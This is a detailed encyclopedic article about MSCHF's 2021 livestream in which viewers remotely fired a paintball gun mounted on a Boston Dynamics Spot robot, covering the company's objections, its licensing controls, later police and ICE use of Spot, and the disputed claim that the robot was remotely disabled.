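# Spot's Rampage: MSCHF's 2021 paintball-gun robot and Boston Dynamics' response

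## The robot, the art group and the livestream of 24 February 2021

Spot's Rampage was an online art event in which strangers took turns steering a four-legged robot with a paintball gun on its back around a mock art gallery in Brooklyn, New York. MSCHF (pronounced "mischief"), a Brooklyn art collective and company, held the event on the afternoon of 24 February 2021. The robot was a Spot that MSCHF had bought from its manufacturer, Boston Dynamics of Waltham, Massachusetts. Boston Dynamics took no part in the event and had publicly condemned it five days earlier.

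### Spot and its maker

Spot is about the size of a large dog. It walks on four legs, climbs stairs and can usually get up after a fall. In 2021 it cost $74,500, which many reporters rounded up to $75,000. Buyers can program the robot and attach equipment such as cameras or an arm with a gripper, so MSCHF could mount a paintball gun on its back without redesigning the robot.

Boston Dynamics put the robot on general sale in the summer of 2020. By the following February it had sold 400 in a year, the BBC reported in *Spot*, and customers were using them on building sites and oil rigs, in mines and in the nuclear industry. A Spot had also checked radiation levels at Chernobyl, according to Gizmodo Australia's report on the paintball event.

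Marc Raibert founded Boston Dynamics in 1992, long before it made Spot, and the American military paid for its original research. Spot's best-known ancestor is BigDog, a larger four-legged robot that the company built with money from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm. The Marines turned BigDog down because it made too much noise, according to Defector's *Boston Dynamics*, a piece that is hostile to the company but covers its finances in some detail. Google bought the firm in 2013 and sold it to the Japanese conglomerate SoftBank in 2017. Two months before the paintball event, SoftBank agreed to sell it to Hyundai in a deal that The Art Newspaper's *Artist collective strap paintball gun to robot dog* put at $1.1 billion.

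Most people knew the robots from YouTube and knew none of this history. By that February, according to Digital Trends' *They strapped a paintball gun onto a Spot robot*, a recent video of the company's robots dancing to "Do You Love Me" had close to 29 million views, a 2018 clip of Spot dancing to Bruno Mars had almost 8 million, and one of a Spot with a gripper opening a door for another Spot had 95 million. MSCHF chose the robot with these videos in mind.

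### MSCHF and its drops

MSCHF described itself at the time as ten people in a small Brooklyn office. About every two weeks it released a new product, which it called a drop, usually in tiny quantities and with no obvious connection to the one before. For the "Jesus Shoes", it filled the soles of Nike trainers with holy water from the River Jordan and priced them at $1,425, according to Bonaime in *A Boston Dynamics Robot Is Being Weaponized, And You Can Control It*. It cut up a Hermès Birkin handbag to make sandals called "Birkinstocks". For "Severed Spots", it cut the coloured dots out of a Damien Hirst print and sold them for $480 each. Fast Company's *Mschf's first museum retrospective is bigger than a big red boot* (2023) counts that work among the group's attempts at gallery art.

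In each case MSCHF bought an expensive item with a famous name on it and altered it in a way the name's owner had not planned. Spot's Rampage, which Perrotin's *Spot's Revenge* (2022) lists as drop number 40, did the same to a robot. Unlike those projects, it offered nothing for sale. It was the group's first livestream, and taking part was free. MSCHF's Daniel Greenberg, head of strategy and growth, and Matthew Rayfield, a programmer, explained the project to the press.

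### The dealings before the event

MSCHF and Boston Dynamics gave reporters broadly similar accounts of their earlier contacts. Michael Perry, Boston Dynamics' vice president of business development, told Digital Trends that MSCHF had approached the company several months earlier about a project with Spot. Perry suggested that a couple of the robots might do some live painting in a gallery, using Spot's new arm, which could draw. He recalled that MSCHF's people called the idea interesting, "and then they disappeared."

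By the company's account, the early conversations seem to have been friendly. *Website lets you control a robot dog armed with a paintball gun* (Smith, 2021) relays remarks from a Boston Dynamics representative, who described MSCHF as a creative group with a record of creative projects. The representative recalled telling the group that any cooperation depended on the robots not hurting people.

MSCHF had its robot by October 2020. According to The Verge's report of 22 February 2021, the team had been working on the drop "since October when they got their hands on the bot." The report survives in an unofficial copy, TechYes' *MSCHF's latest drop lets you control a Boston Dynamics robot*. Vice's *Boston Dynamics* quotes the same interview and credits it to The Verge, which gives some assurance that the copy is accurate. Retellings that date the purchase to February 2021 conflate it with the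 event. The October date is also plausible because Spot had been on general sale only since that summer, and MSCHF would have needed some time to build a gun mount, a control system and a gallery.

MSCHF told the Daily Dot that it went back to Boston Dynamics with its plan for the paintball gun after the robot had arrived at MSCHF's headquarters. Perry said that Boston Dynamics often turned down sales when a customer's purpose broke its rules, but it heard about the gun too late to turn down this one. According to Perry, the company was still happy to help, but a gun was not among the uses it wanted for Spot.

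The date of that disclosure is uncertain. Boston Dynamics posted its public statement on Friday 19 February and opened it with the words "Today we learned". MSCHF announced the event the following Monday, and by then its website had an account of the bargaining that followed the disclosure. If "today" was literal, all of that bargaining took place over a weekend, so Boston Dynamics may have used the word loosely.

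MSCHF and Boston Dynamics gave different accounts of what the company offered at this point. On the event's website, MSCHF wrote that Boston Dynamics "HATED this idea" and had promised "another TWO Spots for FREE if we took the gun off." Two Spots would have been worth $149,000 at list price. A company representative told the Daily Dot that Boston Dynamics, on learning of the gun, suggested alternatives such as fitting the arm and having Spot hold a paintbrush. Neither that account nor Perry's comments to Digital Trends mentioned free robots, and neither outlet printed a direct answer from the company to MSCHF's claim.

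The claim rests on MSCHF's word. The BBC, CBS News' *Boston Dynamics Condemns 'Spot's Rampage' Event* and several others repeated it, but all of them took it from the same website. Perrotin, the gallery that represents MSCHF, later called the offer an attempt to "bribe" the collective. That wording is stronger, but it does not independently confirm the claim.

The two versions may describe one proposal. Perry spoke of "a couple of" Spots painting in a gallery, and MSCHF spoke of two Spots. If Boston Dynamics offered to send two robots for a painting event in place of the shooting, its staff could fairly remember a creative alternative while MSCHF remembered two free robots with a condition attached. The accounts still differ on whether the robots would be lent or given away, and on when the offer was made. Perry placed the painting idea in the first conversations, before the silence, whereas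 the Daily Dot's source placed it after the company knew about the gun. Boston Dynamics may well have suggested it twice.

### How the event worked

The gun was a Tippmann 98, a common paintball marker that fires .68-calibre balls. New York City restricts paintball guns and online shops would not deliver them there, so the team got one from a store that sold both paintball and scuba-diving equipment. Rayfield told The Verge that programming Spot was fairly easy and that the hardest part was making the gun work reliably. People stared when the group took the robot for test walks on Brooklyn pavements.

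MSCHF built a small white-walled gallery at its headquarters and filled it with its own work rather than real masterpieces, along with statues and stacks of boxes as targets.

Viewers opened the event's website on their phones, and every two minutes the site gave one of them, chosen at random, control of Spot. There was no queue or payment and, according to Greenberg, no data collection. The chosen viewer's phone worked much like a games controller with two sticks. The driver could walk Spot around and fire the gun while watching the room on the screen, with a second view from a camera on the robot. Commands reached the robot after a short lag, which The Verge's reporter found easy enough to compensate for.

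People therefore did all the steering and shooting. Spot's software kept the robot balanced as it walked, stopped it from running into things and tried to stand it up when it fell. It did not pick targets or decide when to fire. MSCHF was open about this. Its website advertised a "remote controlled war dog" and described a fear of an oppressor who could pull a trigger from somewhere else. In technical terms, the event was closer to flying a drone than to releasing an autonomous weapon, and The Verge's reporter made the same comparison after operating the robot.

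### The previews

In the days before the event, MSCHF let several journalists drive the robot, and their accounts are the most detailed descriptions of how it behaved. The Digital Trends writer steered it from thousands of miles away and had it charging around the gallery within half a minute of receiving the link.

The Daily Dot's reporter tested the robot's limits. The robot was responsive, but each time the reporter tried to ram it into a stack of boxes, its obstacle detection kept it from hitting them head-on. It would only brush against things. It fell over twice on a slick patch in a far corner of the gallery, and both times it rolled over and stood up by itself.

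In The Verge's session, the robot slipped after about ten minutes on paint that earlier drivers had left on the floor, and this time it stayed down. MSCHF's staff said it was stuck and could not get up without human help. Spot could therefore right itself after some falls but not all. In both sessions the trouble began with a slippery floor, which was a bad sign for an event meant to spray more paint around the room.

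Greenberg was already unimpressed with Spot, telling The Verge that it did little except walk and that what Boston Dynamics' videos showed was "not really actually doable once you have it." But Greenberg and the colleagues who had built the armed version said it was frightening to have it walk towards them with a gun on top.

### The public event

The livestream began at 1 p.m. Eastern time on Wednesday 24 February, and MSCHF had planned for it to last a few hours. Inquirer's *Art installation showcases robo-dog paintball rampage* (2021), published the following day, describes randomly chosen users taking two-minute turns in the small gallery. Boing Boing's *Artists outfitted robot dog Spot with a paintball gun* (2021) describes visitors firing from their phones at statues and other targets.

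Little else is recorded about the event. Most outlets covered it beforehand and did not return to it. The best description of how it ended is in *A Step Backward For Ogres Everywhere*, a humorous blog post from 8 March by the game designer Steve Jackson (2021). Jackson wrote that the armed robot looked suitably sinister but "stumbled more and more as the carnage went on" and finished curled up in a corner. One of its targets was a Venus de Milo. Jackson gives no times and does not mention watching the stream live.

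Other, shorter accounts also indicate that the robot broke down. The Conversation's *Is Spot a good dog*, an article by researchers who had studied public reactions to the robot, reports that the event ended with Spot "failing to function correctly". Matthew Rayfield's *Spot's Rampage*, a short page on the programmer's website, says the robot "didn't make it very long". Perrotin's text describes the drivers gradually destroying both the space and the robot. Two of these four sources come from MSCHF's side, but MSCHF had no evident reason to make its own show sound shorter than it was, and it seems safe to accept that the robot broke down in some way.

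None of the four sources gives the exact time the robot stopped or the number of people who drove it. At two minutes a turn, thirty people could drive it in an hour, so even in a full afternoon at most about a hundred viewers would have had a turn.

The cause is also uncertain. It was most likely wet paint, given what had happened in the previews and Jackson's account of a robot that stumbled more as time went on. Damage from repeated falls could have contributed. Perrotin also states that Boston Dynamics disabled the robot remotely, but does not say when, and a remote shutdown would not be expected to make the robot gradually less steady during the show.

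MSCHF had said on its website that it would not run the game again, but that "Spot may be back" and it could not say much more yet.

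## What MSCHF argued and how Boston Dynamics answered

MSCHF argued that Spot was a police and military machine that the public had learned to like from dance videos. Boston Dynamics described it as an industrial tool that kept people out of dangerous places, and said films and television had taught the public to fear it for no good reason.

### MSCHF's argument

MSCHF made its case in a manifesto and a Q&A on the event's website. In the manifesto's best-known line, which The Art Newspaper and several other outlets printed, MSCHF called Spot an "empathy missile, shaped like man's best friend". It wrote that killer robots would come to America "wrapped in fur, carrying a ball", and that the police and the military would "definitely" use Spot to murder people. In a passage that Smith quotes, MSCHF argued that police departments have strong unions, but nobody needs to break a union of robots,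 and "a robot can union bust you." MSCHF answered the question of who would lose the game by saying the human race would, "when remote-operated dogs of war become commonplace."

Rayfield and Greenberg made the argument more carefully to Digital Trends. Rayfield argued that Boston Dynamics' videos were shifting the Overton window, the range of things the public finds acceptable. People who had watched Spot dance, Rayfield said, would think "cute dancing dog" when they first met one in person, and would feel less threatened than they should. Rayfield wondered whether such robots would be patrolling city streets in five or ten years "with whatever on top of them". Greenberg added that the YouTubers who got early access to Spot had all done "cute, normalizing things" with it.

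Greenberg's other argument rested on Boston Dynamics' military funding and Spot's $75,000 price. Greenberg said of buyers other than MSCHF, "It's not the people that are going to be making little YouTube videos," implying institutions with large budgets, such as police forces and armies. Greenberg said MSCHF was "not entirely sure" what use the company had originally intended for the robot.

MSCHF used the gun to break Spot's association with cute videos. According to Digital Trends, no picture of an armed Spot had appeared online before. Greenberg compared the work to an onion. Viewers would come for a free game, notice the gun, and then start to wonder where these robots were going. Smith reports that MSCHF also wanted them to feel a "distinct chill" along with the thrill of pulling the trigger, so it thought a paintbrush would miss the point. Drivers who enjoyed shooting up a room from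 a sofa would know firsthand how easy remote violence could be.

### Boston Dynamics' answer

In a Twitter statement on 19 February 2021 (20 February in some time zones) that did not name MSCHF, Boston Dynamics condemned any portrayal of its robots that "promotes violence, harm, or intimidation". The company said that it checked every purchase request against the US government's lists of denied persons and entities, and that its terms of sale forbade buyers from using the robot to harm or intimidate anyone. It granted that "provocative art can help push useful dialogue" about technology, but said that this work "fundamentally misrepresents Spot" and how the robot was already improving people's lives.

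The company's claim accurately described how customers were using Spot that winter. The buyers the BBC listed were industrial. Two months later, Boston Dynamics put the number of Spots in the field at about 500, of which police departments had four, or less than 1 per cent (Morris, 2021, *Bad dog! NYPD kennels its robotic K9 after backlash*).

Perry gave the fuller defence to Digital Trends, saying that MSCHF was retelling the usual story about robots, in which the machine is sentient, "here to hurt people" and "an instrument of power". Perry thought this story was damaging because people who assume Spot is there to hurt them will miss what it is good for. Perry had seen it go into mines that might collapse and irradiated places where a person would otherwise have had to go. On this account, the light-hearted videos correct an existing prejudice. Perry acknowledged the DARPA money but said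 that the company was not building weaponized robots for the military.

Perry also insisted that the rule against harm and intimidation applied to every customer, "police, government — even folks like MSCHF". Two or three months earlier, Perry said, the company had turned down "a pretty lucrative sale" to a haunted house that wanted the robots for a jump scare. The example helps the company's case because it gave up money to keep its robots from scaring even people who would have paid to be scared.

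### The videos, the price and the gun

There is some evidence that the videos did not work as MSCHF feared. Researchers writing in The Conversation had studied 88,970 tweets about Spot, posted between 2007 and 2020, and found the public much less positive than Boston Dynamics would have liked. Dark humour, sarcasm and suspicion recurred, and "terrifying", "war" and "doomed" were prominent among the negative words. People who tweet about robots are not the whole public, and the study could not show how much more hostile the tweets would have been without the dancing videos. Still, the finding counts against Rayfield's view that the videos had charmed people out of their fears. It fits better with Perry's account that the company made such videos because people were already afraid.

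Robert Playter, Boston Dynamics' chief executive, had dismissed the negative reactions as "fiction" that came from the "rogue robot story", but the researchers thought they were reasonable, given the military funding behind the technology and the many things a customer could mount on it.

MSCHF's manifesto also contradicts Rayfield. MSCHF claimed there that everyone "takes one look at cute little Spot and knows" what the police and the military will do with it. If that were true, MSCHF wouldn't have needed a paintball gun to show people. Rayfield's version is the one worth arguing with, because MSCHF wrote the manifesto for effect.

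MSCHF's argument from price is weak. Few hobbyists can afford Spot, but a mining company can pay for it as easily as a police department can, and industrial firms were doing most of the buying in 2021. The funding history shows that the Pentagon once wanted legged robots, but not who would want Spot. MSCHF could have found better support in a remark by Boston Dynamics' founder, Marc Raibert. He had told a conference that Spot would "probably have military customers", in 2017 according to The Art Newspaper or 2019 according to The Conversation. Raibert added that hurting a person with Spot would void the terms of its sale, and he expected it to do mainly "mundane tasks". The Conversation reports that the French armed forces tried Spot in combat exercises in the month after the paintball event, so MSCHF was right that soldiers would take an interest, as Raibert had already said was likely.

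MSCHF added the gun itself, showing that a small team could arm a Spot with a paintball marker from a shop, which Vice found "somewhat disconcerting". This did not show what Boston Dynamics had planned, because a robot that can carry a camera or an arm can also carry a gun. Vice remarked that John Deere does not denounce farmers who shoot at beer cans from their tractors. Even a sympathetic post on a robotics forum, *MSCHF mounted a remote-control paintball gun to Spot*, conceded that people could easily misuse any heavy, powerful outdoor machine as a weapon. Its author wanted manufacturers to build in safeguards for that reason.

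MSCHF has a fair answer to this objection, because its main prediction was about buyers, who can arm a robot whatever its maker intended. But the objection does weaken Greenberg's hints about the "actual intended use case".

### Criticism or publicity

Some observers doubted that MSCHF had a serious point. The Daily Dot's reporter wrote that the goal appeared to be "nothing more than a little chaos", with perhaps some questions about the misuse of robots. Defector, which was far harder on Boston Dynamics, still described MSCHF as a company that "essentially sells virality". Rayfield gave some support to these doubts by telling Digital Trends that if Boston Dynamics shut the robot down, there would be "a whole second wave of press", which would be great for the project. Boston Dynamics had already helped generate the first wave by condemning the event before anyone else had heard of it.

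MSCHF plainly wanted publicity, but that does not make its criticism insincere. It objected to the effect of Boston Dynamics' publicity, and had to reach some of the same audience to counter that effect. Rayfield wanted the second wave of press because people would then ask what the company did not want them to see. A more serious weakness was that the game was enjoyable. A viewer could fire at statues for two minutes and never reach the inner layers of Greenberg's onion. A writer for The Next Web (2021) explained the warning about killer robots and quoted the manifesto, but finished by saying that it sounded "like a lot of fun".

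### The charge of a double standard

Several journalists thought that Boston Dynamics could not fairly object to intimidation while it supplied the police. Vice wrote that, apart from the company's own advertising, the most publicized uses of Spot were by police, and that these were "not significantly different from the future imagined by MSCHF". The Massachusetts State Police had tried a Spot in 2019 as a remote observation device. The New York Police Department (NYPD) had brought one to the scene of a shooting in 2020. Honolulu's police had spent $150,045 of federal pandemic relief on theirs.

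Tangermann called this "a gross double standard" in the Futurism article *Boston Dynamics Mad Someone Used Their Terrifying RoboDog as Intended*, and argued that a company that truly cared about intimidation would not have sold robots to "militarized police departments". Defector asked whether Boston Dynamics believed that its robots could do harm only during illegal activity. The question matters because most police work is legal, so a rule that customers must obey the law does little to restrain the police. Any restraint has to come from the separate rule against harm and intimidation.

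Perry replied that the Massachusetts police used Spot to take people out of dangerous situations, not to create danger. The argument can apply to suspects and bystanders as well as officers, since an officer who looks into a room through a robot's camera is in no danger and has less reason to shoot.

The haunted house case makes the company's position harder to defend, however. Boston Dynamics refused because the robots would scare people, even though nobody proposed to arm them. By its own standard, a robot can intimidate without a weapon, so the company cannot answer its critics just by pointing out that police Spots are unarmed. It also has to show that the police do not use them to frighten anyone.

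A later case shows how hard that is. *A $100,000 Robot Dog Is Becoming Standard in Policing* (Kelly, 2025), a Bloomberg article, describes a 2024 standoff in Hyannis, Massachusetts, where a man held his mother hostage at knifepoint and fired at officers. The state police sent in Spot to corner him, then used tear gas. "The suspect was stunned, thinking 'What is this dog?'" said John Ragosa, the trooper who operated the robot. Few people would object to this use of Spot. But Ragosa counted the man's shock as part of the robot's success, and the people running the haunted house had wanted Spot for the same effect. Boston Dynamics could reasonably say that frightening someone is justified in a rescue but not for entertainment, though the rule as Perry stated it makes no exception for rescues.

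MSCHF and Boston Dynamics disagreed about where the harm lies. Boston Dynamics objected to weapons and to customers who wanted to scare people. MSCHF's manifesto was mostly about weapons too, but its supporters in the press thought even an unarmed robot was intimidating when police walked it through a neighbourhood. An incident in New York the day before the livestream illustrated that worry much better than the paintball gun did.

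### The New York police robot

The NYPD acquired its Spot in December 2020, according to a University of Michigan (2024) report, and it became known as Digidog. On 23 February 2021 officers took it to a home invasion in the Bronx, where somebody filmed it. On the company's terms the deployment was a success. The camera let the police confirm that the suspects had fled without sending officers into the line of fire, according to a news item on Boston Dynamics' own website. The NYPD defended itself by pointing out that it had used robots in hostage and hazardous-material incidents since the 1970s, in a tweet that appears in Snopes' *Does the NYPD Use Robot Dogs in Its Police Work?*

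The video still caused an outcry. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York objected to the testing of "robotic surveillance ground drones" on poor communities of colour whose schools lacked resources, according to The Hill's *Ocasio-Cortez slams use of robotic police dog in Bronx community*. When the police later took the robot into a public housing complex, State Senator Brad Hoylman told reporters that the residents, who might already mistrust the police, "deserve policing that is humane and human", Police Magazine reports. Both politicians were worried about surveillance, money and which neighbourhoods the police had chosen, and neither complaint depended on the robot carrying a gun. In March, however, the city councilman Ben Kallos proposed a ban on "weaponized robots" in the NYPD.

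The department ended its $94,000 lease on 22 April, about four months early. John Miller, its deputy commissioner for intelligence and counterterrorism, complained that people had found the language "to somehow make this evil". A spokesperson for Mayor Bill de Blasio was "glad the Digidog was put down". Morris attributes the cancellation to public anger over privacy and aggressive displays of force, especially in poor communities. MSCHF's event may have added to that anger, but nothing in these accounts connects it to the decision.

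In April 2023, two years after the cancellation, de Blasio's successor, Eric Adams, a former police officer, announced that the city would buy two Spots for $750,000 for use in hostage situations and other emergencies. The robots would carry no weapons. Engadget's *NYPD's Spot Robot is back for use in 'hazardous situations'* reports that Adams blamed the cancellation on "a few loud people" and quotes a critic who called the robot "a knockoff RoboCop". City & State (2023) reports that the police commissioner, Keechant Sewell, promised that the department would use its new equipment openly and without facial recognition.

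### Police use from 2025

By November 2025 more than 60 bomb squads and SWAT teams in the United States and Canada were using Spot, according to data Boston Dynamics gave Kelly. One robot per team would be about 3 per cent of the roughly 2,000 in operation worldwide, up from under 1 per cent for police everywhere in 2021. The true share was higher, since Houston had three and the Massachusetts State Police two, and Italy's national police and the Dutch defence ministry were also customers. Most buyers were still industrial, so Boston Dynamics' description of the typical Spot remained accurate, but the police use that MSCHF had predicted had grown quickly.

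Beryl Lipton of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had also made Rayfield's argument about cuteness. She told Kelly that she was wary of the "affectionate framing of calling it a dog", because it made people comfortable with what was really "another piece of police technology". Ryan Calo, who teaches robotics law at the University of Washington, thought that people had sound reasons to find police robots disconcerting and that overuse would damage trust in the police. But he approved of using robots in situations that a department had specified in writing beforehand.

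Police and security forces bought or borrowed more robot dogs in 2026. Four guarded the World Cup's broadcast centre in Dallas and its stadium outside New York. In November, Seattle's bomb squad introduced a $360,000 Spot and was already planning to buy a second, according to TechSpot's *Seattle police bomb squad buys $360,000 Spot robot dog* (2026). Seattle's police said that Spot cannot be equipped with weapons. MSCHF had shown that it physically can be, so the police were presumably referring to the rules for its use.

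The year's fiercest argument was about Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that arrests and deports immigrants. *ICE Plans to Spends Millions on Boston Dynamics Dog Robots* (Cox, 2026) reported in August that ICE planned to spend $1 million to $2 million on Spots for "inspection, situational awareness, and hazard assessment". The Next Web's *ICE plans to buy Boston Dynamics robot dogs without running a competition* (2026) pointed out that nothing in the procurement record suggested weapons. By late September, according to *New records detail ICE's plan for four-legged robots named 'Spot'* (Terpstra, 2026), the agency had a contract to use Spot in hazardous places such as tunnels under the south-west border.

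Boston Dynamics answered much as Perry had in 2021. It told reporters that its robots "keep people out of harm's way" and that it strictly prohibited any attempt to weaponize them. The company now also requires American police customers to publish a policy on how they will use Spot before they start, according to NHPR's *ICE plans to buy robot dogs made in Mass* (2026). It did not respond to questions about what would happen to a customer who broke its rules.

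Patrick Eddington of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, doubted that such rules would help anyone in the field. In *ICE plans for robodogs met with concern by privacy experts*, Eddington told FedScoop that if ICE agents used the robots to corral migrants during a chase, Boston Dynamics could do nothing to protect them. The migrants would depend on the restraint of the agent with the controller and, afterwards, on the courts. A ban on weapons would not apply in this example because the robots are unarmed.

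Local campaigners wanted the company to drop ICE as a customer. They called a rally outside its Waltham headquarters for 20 October, and on their page *Robodogs* Anne Fabiny of the De-ICE Action Network vowed to continue until Boston Dynamics "terminates ICE's license". In their petition, *Boston Dynamics, Pull the Plug*, the campaigners say the company has sold ICE four robots, but they also call the sale "planned". They warn that the robots could spy on innocent people or spray them with irritants, but their main objection is to ICE itself, which they call "a rogue force".

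## The warranty threat and the disputed shutdown of the robot

A buyer of Spot owns the robot but only licenses the software that makes it walk. Boston Dynamics has claimed the power to terminate that licence since it put Spot on general sale, and campaigners want it to terminate ICE's. MSCHF's gallery says the company disabled the paintball robot remotely, but there is little evidence for this.

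### Refusing a sale, voiding a warranty and revoking a licence

Boston Dynamics said in its February 2021 statement that its products "cannot be used to harm or intimidate people or animals" and that customers who broke its terms would void the warranty. Perry explained licence revocation separately, in the interview with Digital Trends. Press reports tended to treat the two measures as one. The BBC wrote that a Spot without a warranty could not be updated, though Perry had linked updates to the licence.

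Boston Dynamics checks buyers before a sale and can turn one down simply because it dislikes the plan, but these checks have no effect on a robot it has already delivered. Perry told the Associated Press in June 2020, in an interview that Gadgets 360 carried, that the company had refused a haunted house because the idea "frames the robot in a negative context." In February 2021 Perry said the company had refused a haunted house two or three months earlier, so either two haunted houses applied or Perry had the date wrong.

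Boston Dynamics still refuses sales on these grounds. According to Semafor's *Worker backlash over flash bang grenades sank Boston Dynamics robot deal*, the company called off a sale to a police supplier after employees protested the idea of attaching flash-bang grenades to Spot. A spokesperson cited the company's pledge against weaponization. But refusing a sale could not have stopped MSCHF, which already had its robot when it disclosed the gun.

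Voiding the warranty does not stop a robot from working, but its owner has to pay for any repairs, and Perry told the Associated Press that Boston Dynamics could decline to do them. That would worry a mining company much more than MSCHF, which was about to let strangers damage its robot. The warranty might not have covered the likely damage anyway. The current version of Boston Dynamics' *Spot Terms and Conditions of Sale*, dated 11 December 2025, normally covers the robot for twelve months and does not count falls as defects.

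Boston Dynamics can stop a working Spot only by revoking its software licence. Under the current terms, the buyer owns the machine from delivery, but Boston Dynamics keeps the software and licenses it to the buyer. Perry told Digital Trends that if the company found a robot with a particular serial number "being used in illegal or harmful way", it would revoke the licence. The robot could then no longer connect to the company's server for firmware updates, and it "won't be active anymore." Perry denied that the company could "reach into the back-end of the robot and flip a switch" to turn it off immediately.

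Perry's comments from June 2020 help to explain the delay. Perry said that Boston Dynamics could choose not to renew a licence and that the robot would eventually deactivate. That suggests the licence had an expiry date, so a robot might keep walking for some time after the company decided to stop it.

The release notes in Sphere Drones' *Boston Dynamics Spot software release version 3.1* fit this reading. They list automatic licence updates from a company server as a new feature, and also mention a manual process. If MSCHF's robot relied on the manual process, Boston Dynamics could have stopped the robot working by not issuing the next licence, even if the robot was offline and received no command. Boston Dynamics' *Spot Privacy Notice* (2026) confirms that Spot does not need internet access.

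### Whether the paintball gun broke the terms

A couple of days before the livestream, Perry told Digital Trends that it was "unclear" whether the project violated the terms. The company was evaluating its legal options, but Perry sounded resigned to the event and said that MSCHF's people would "do what they do with the robot."

The doubt was reasonable under the rule as the company had stated it. The drivers were shooting at walls and statues in an otherwise empty room. If nobody was there to be harmed, the company's case depended on the word "intimidate". MSCHF's staff had said that the armed robot frightened them, and the group also wanted to unsettle viewers. But the staff had built it themselves, and viewers could stop watching if they were frightened.

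Boston Dynamics could have replied that visitors to a haunted house are also volunteers. However, a company needs less justification to refuse a sale than to punish a customer afterwards, because it then has to show that the customer broke the contract. Boston Dynamics' public statement had condemned the "portrayal" of its technology as violent, but portraying a robot as dangerous is different from using it to intimidate someone.

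Boston Dynamics may have had a simpler argument. Buyers in 2020 had to agree not to arm the robots or intentionally use them as weapons, according to the Associated Press report *Dog-like robots now on sale in the US* (The Star, 2020). If MSCHF accepted that condition, Boston Dynamics only had to show that a paintball gun was a weapon, not that it frightened anyone. A company spokesperson later said the policy against weaponization dated from Spot's commercial launch in 2020, Seitz reported in *Boston Dynamics, which makes a robot dog you can put a gun on* (Daily Dot, 2022).

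This makes Perry's "unclear" harder to understand. Perry may have doubted that sports equipment counted as a weapon, or may not have wanted to commit the company before its lawyers had decided what to do. The ban on illegal use might also have applied, given New York City's restrictions on paintball guns, but Perry did not accuse MSCHF of breaking the law.

Boston Dynamics' current terms would be harder for MSCHF to dispute. Besides deliberate harm and intimidation, they forbid customers to use Spot as a weapon or "to enable any weapon". A robot that carries and aims a paintball gun probably enables a weapon, regardless of who is present. After such a breach, the licence will "automatically and immediately terminate", and the company "may disable some or all Product functionality". This goes further than the slow process Perry described. The customer also loses the contract's protection against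 claims for indirect losses.

It is uncertain how much of this was in MSCHF's contract. Boston Dynamics' *An ethical approach to mobile robots in our communities* shows that the ban on enabling weapons was in place by the 2022 pledge or soon after.

### Spot's Revenge

The robot went back on display in November 2022, about twenty months after the livestream, in MSCHF's exhibition *No More Tears, I'm Lovin' It* at Perrotin's New York gallery, which MSCHF had turned into a mock shopping mall. The robot was now a sculpture called *Spot's Revenge*. MSCHF had covered its inactive body "with as many guns as it could possibly fit", according to Perrotin, which called it a "robotic corpse" and "a portent of robots to come". The exhibition also included swords forged from guns that the public had sent in to be melted down, according to designboom's *from distorted sneakers to LSD beverages & guns*.

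Perrotin attributed the robot's condition to Boston Dynamics, writing that the company had "remotely disabled" MSCHF's "legally-purchased" robot "via an undisclosed backdoor". Perrotin did not say when this happened or how MSCHF knew. A designboom article repeats the claim in almost the same words and names no other source, so it adds no independent support. Hypebeast's *MSCHF Takes Over Perrotin NYC* (2022) describes the sculpture without mentioning a shutdown.

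Boston Dynamics appears never to have confirmed or denied the claim in public. Its spokespeople answered questions about weaponized robots in October 2022 for Seitz's article and for Gizmodo's *Boston Dynamics Promises Not to Make a Robocop*. Both articles mention the quarrel with MSCHF but not a shutdown. But they came out a month before the exhibition opened, so the company may not yet have had a claim to answer.

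MSCHF's own people have added little. Rayfield's page on the project mentions the robot's short life but does not blame Boston Dynamics. Phaidon's *New books for the new year* includes a caption from *Made by MSCHF* (2025), a book by two of the group's founders, Kevin Wiesner and Lukas Bentel, with Karen Wong. The caption describes the performance but not what became of the robot.

A caption and a very short web page might not mention a shutdown even if one happened. It is odder that MSCHF did not publicize one more at the time, since Rayfield had looked forward to the attention it would bring. If Boston Dynamics did disable the robot in 2021, MSCHF seems to have said little about it until it had a sculpture to show.

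### Testing the gallery's claim

The word "undisclosed" is wrong if Perrotin meant licence revocation. Perry had described that power to the Associated Press eight months before the event and to Digital Trends in the week of the livestream. Rayfield had already worked out from the documentation supplied with the robot that Boston Dynamics seemed to have "some way of shutting [Spot] down". MSCHF also told visitors to its website that "if our Spot stops working just know they have a backdoor override", a passage Inquirer Technology printed the day after the event. Perrotin may have meant a different, secret mechanism, in which case Perry's denial of an instant switch was false, but neither the gallery nor MSCHF has offered evidence of such a mechanism.

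The robot's failure during the livestream is not good evidence of a remote shutdown either, since it had been slipping and falling before it stopped. Boston Dynamics' *Spot User Guide* lists liquids among the things that can make a floor too slippery for Spot. According to the guide, if Spot loses its wireless connection to the controller, it also sits down after three seconds and its motors shut off after eight. On the livestream, a dropped connection could have looked much like a remote shutdown.

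The NYPD already had a Spot when Spot's Rampage debuted, although Perrotin wrote that Boston Dynamics "rolled out a partnership with the NYPD" the day after. The police had shown the robot at the scene of a shooting in 2020, as Vice mentioned in an article published before the livestream. The Bronx deployment that caused the outcry took place on 23 February, the day before the livestream.

Perrotin may have been counting from 22 February, when MSCHF announced the project, which would put the Bronx video one day later. But the police were using a robot they had leased months earlier, and Boston Dynamics was not launching anything. The gallery made a coincidence look like the company's response to MSCHF. That is a reason to be careful with its account of the shutdown, which also presents an event with several possible causes as something Boston Dynamics did.

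The shutdown claim may still be true. Boston Dynamics could deactivate the robot and had publicly said under what conditions it would do so. It had also condemned the project and was considering its legal options. MSCHF had hinted that Spot might return after the livestream, but the robot apparently did not reappear until it had been made into a sculpture. Either a revoked licence or serious damage would explain its absence.

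The evidence best fits an ordinary failure on 24 February, followed by a permanent shutdown later, when Boston Dynamics revoked the robot's licence or let it expire. "Remotely disabled" would then be a dramatic but fair description. It is also possible that the drivers wrecked the robot, and that blaming Boston Dynamics made the sculpture more interesting. A dated error message or a letter from Boston Dynamics could settle the question, but neither side appears to have published one.

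### Control after the sale

According to Gizmodo Australia, MSCHF's website jokingly answered the question of whether Boston Dynamics approved of the project with "We're just dog sitting for a friend." MSCHF's legal position did somewhat resemble looking after someone else's robot. Rayfield complained that although MSCHF had bought the robot outright instead of leasing one, Boston Dynamics "still can basically revoke your access."

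Vice took Boston Dynamics' statement to mean that the company had no control over a Spot after selling it, and approved. It argued that too many companies had used terms of service and licensing agreements "to end the very concept of ownership." Boston Dynamics had in fact kept the kind of control Vice was criticizing, which makes Vice's objection more relevant.

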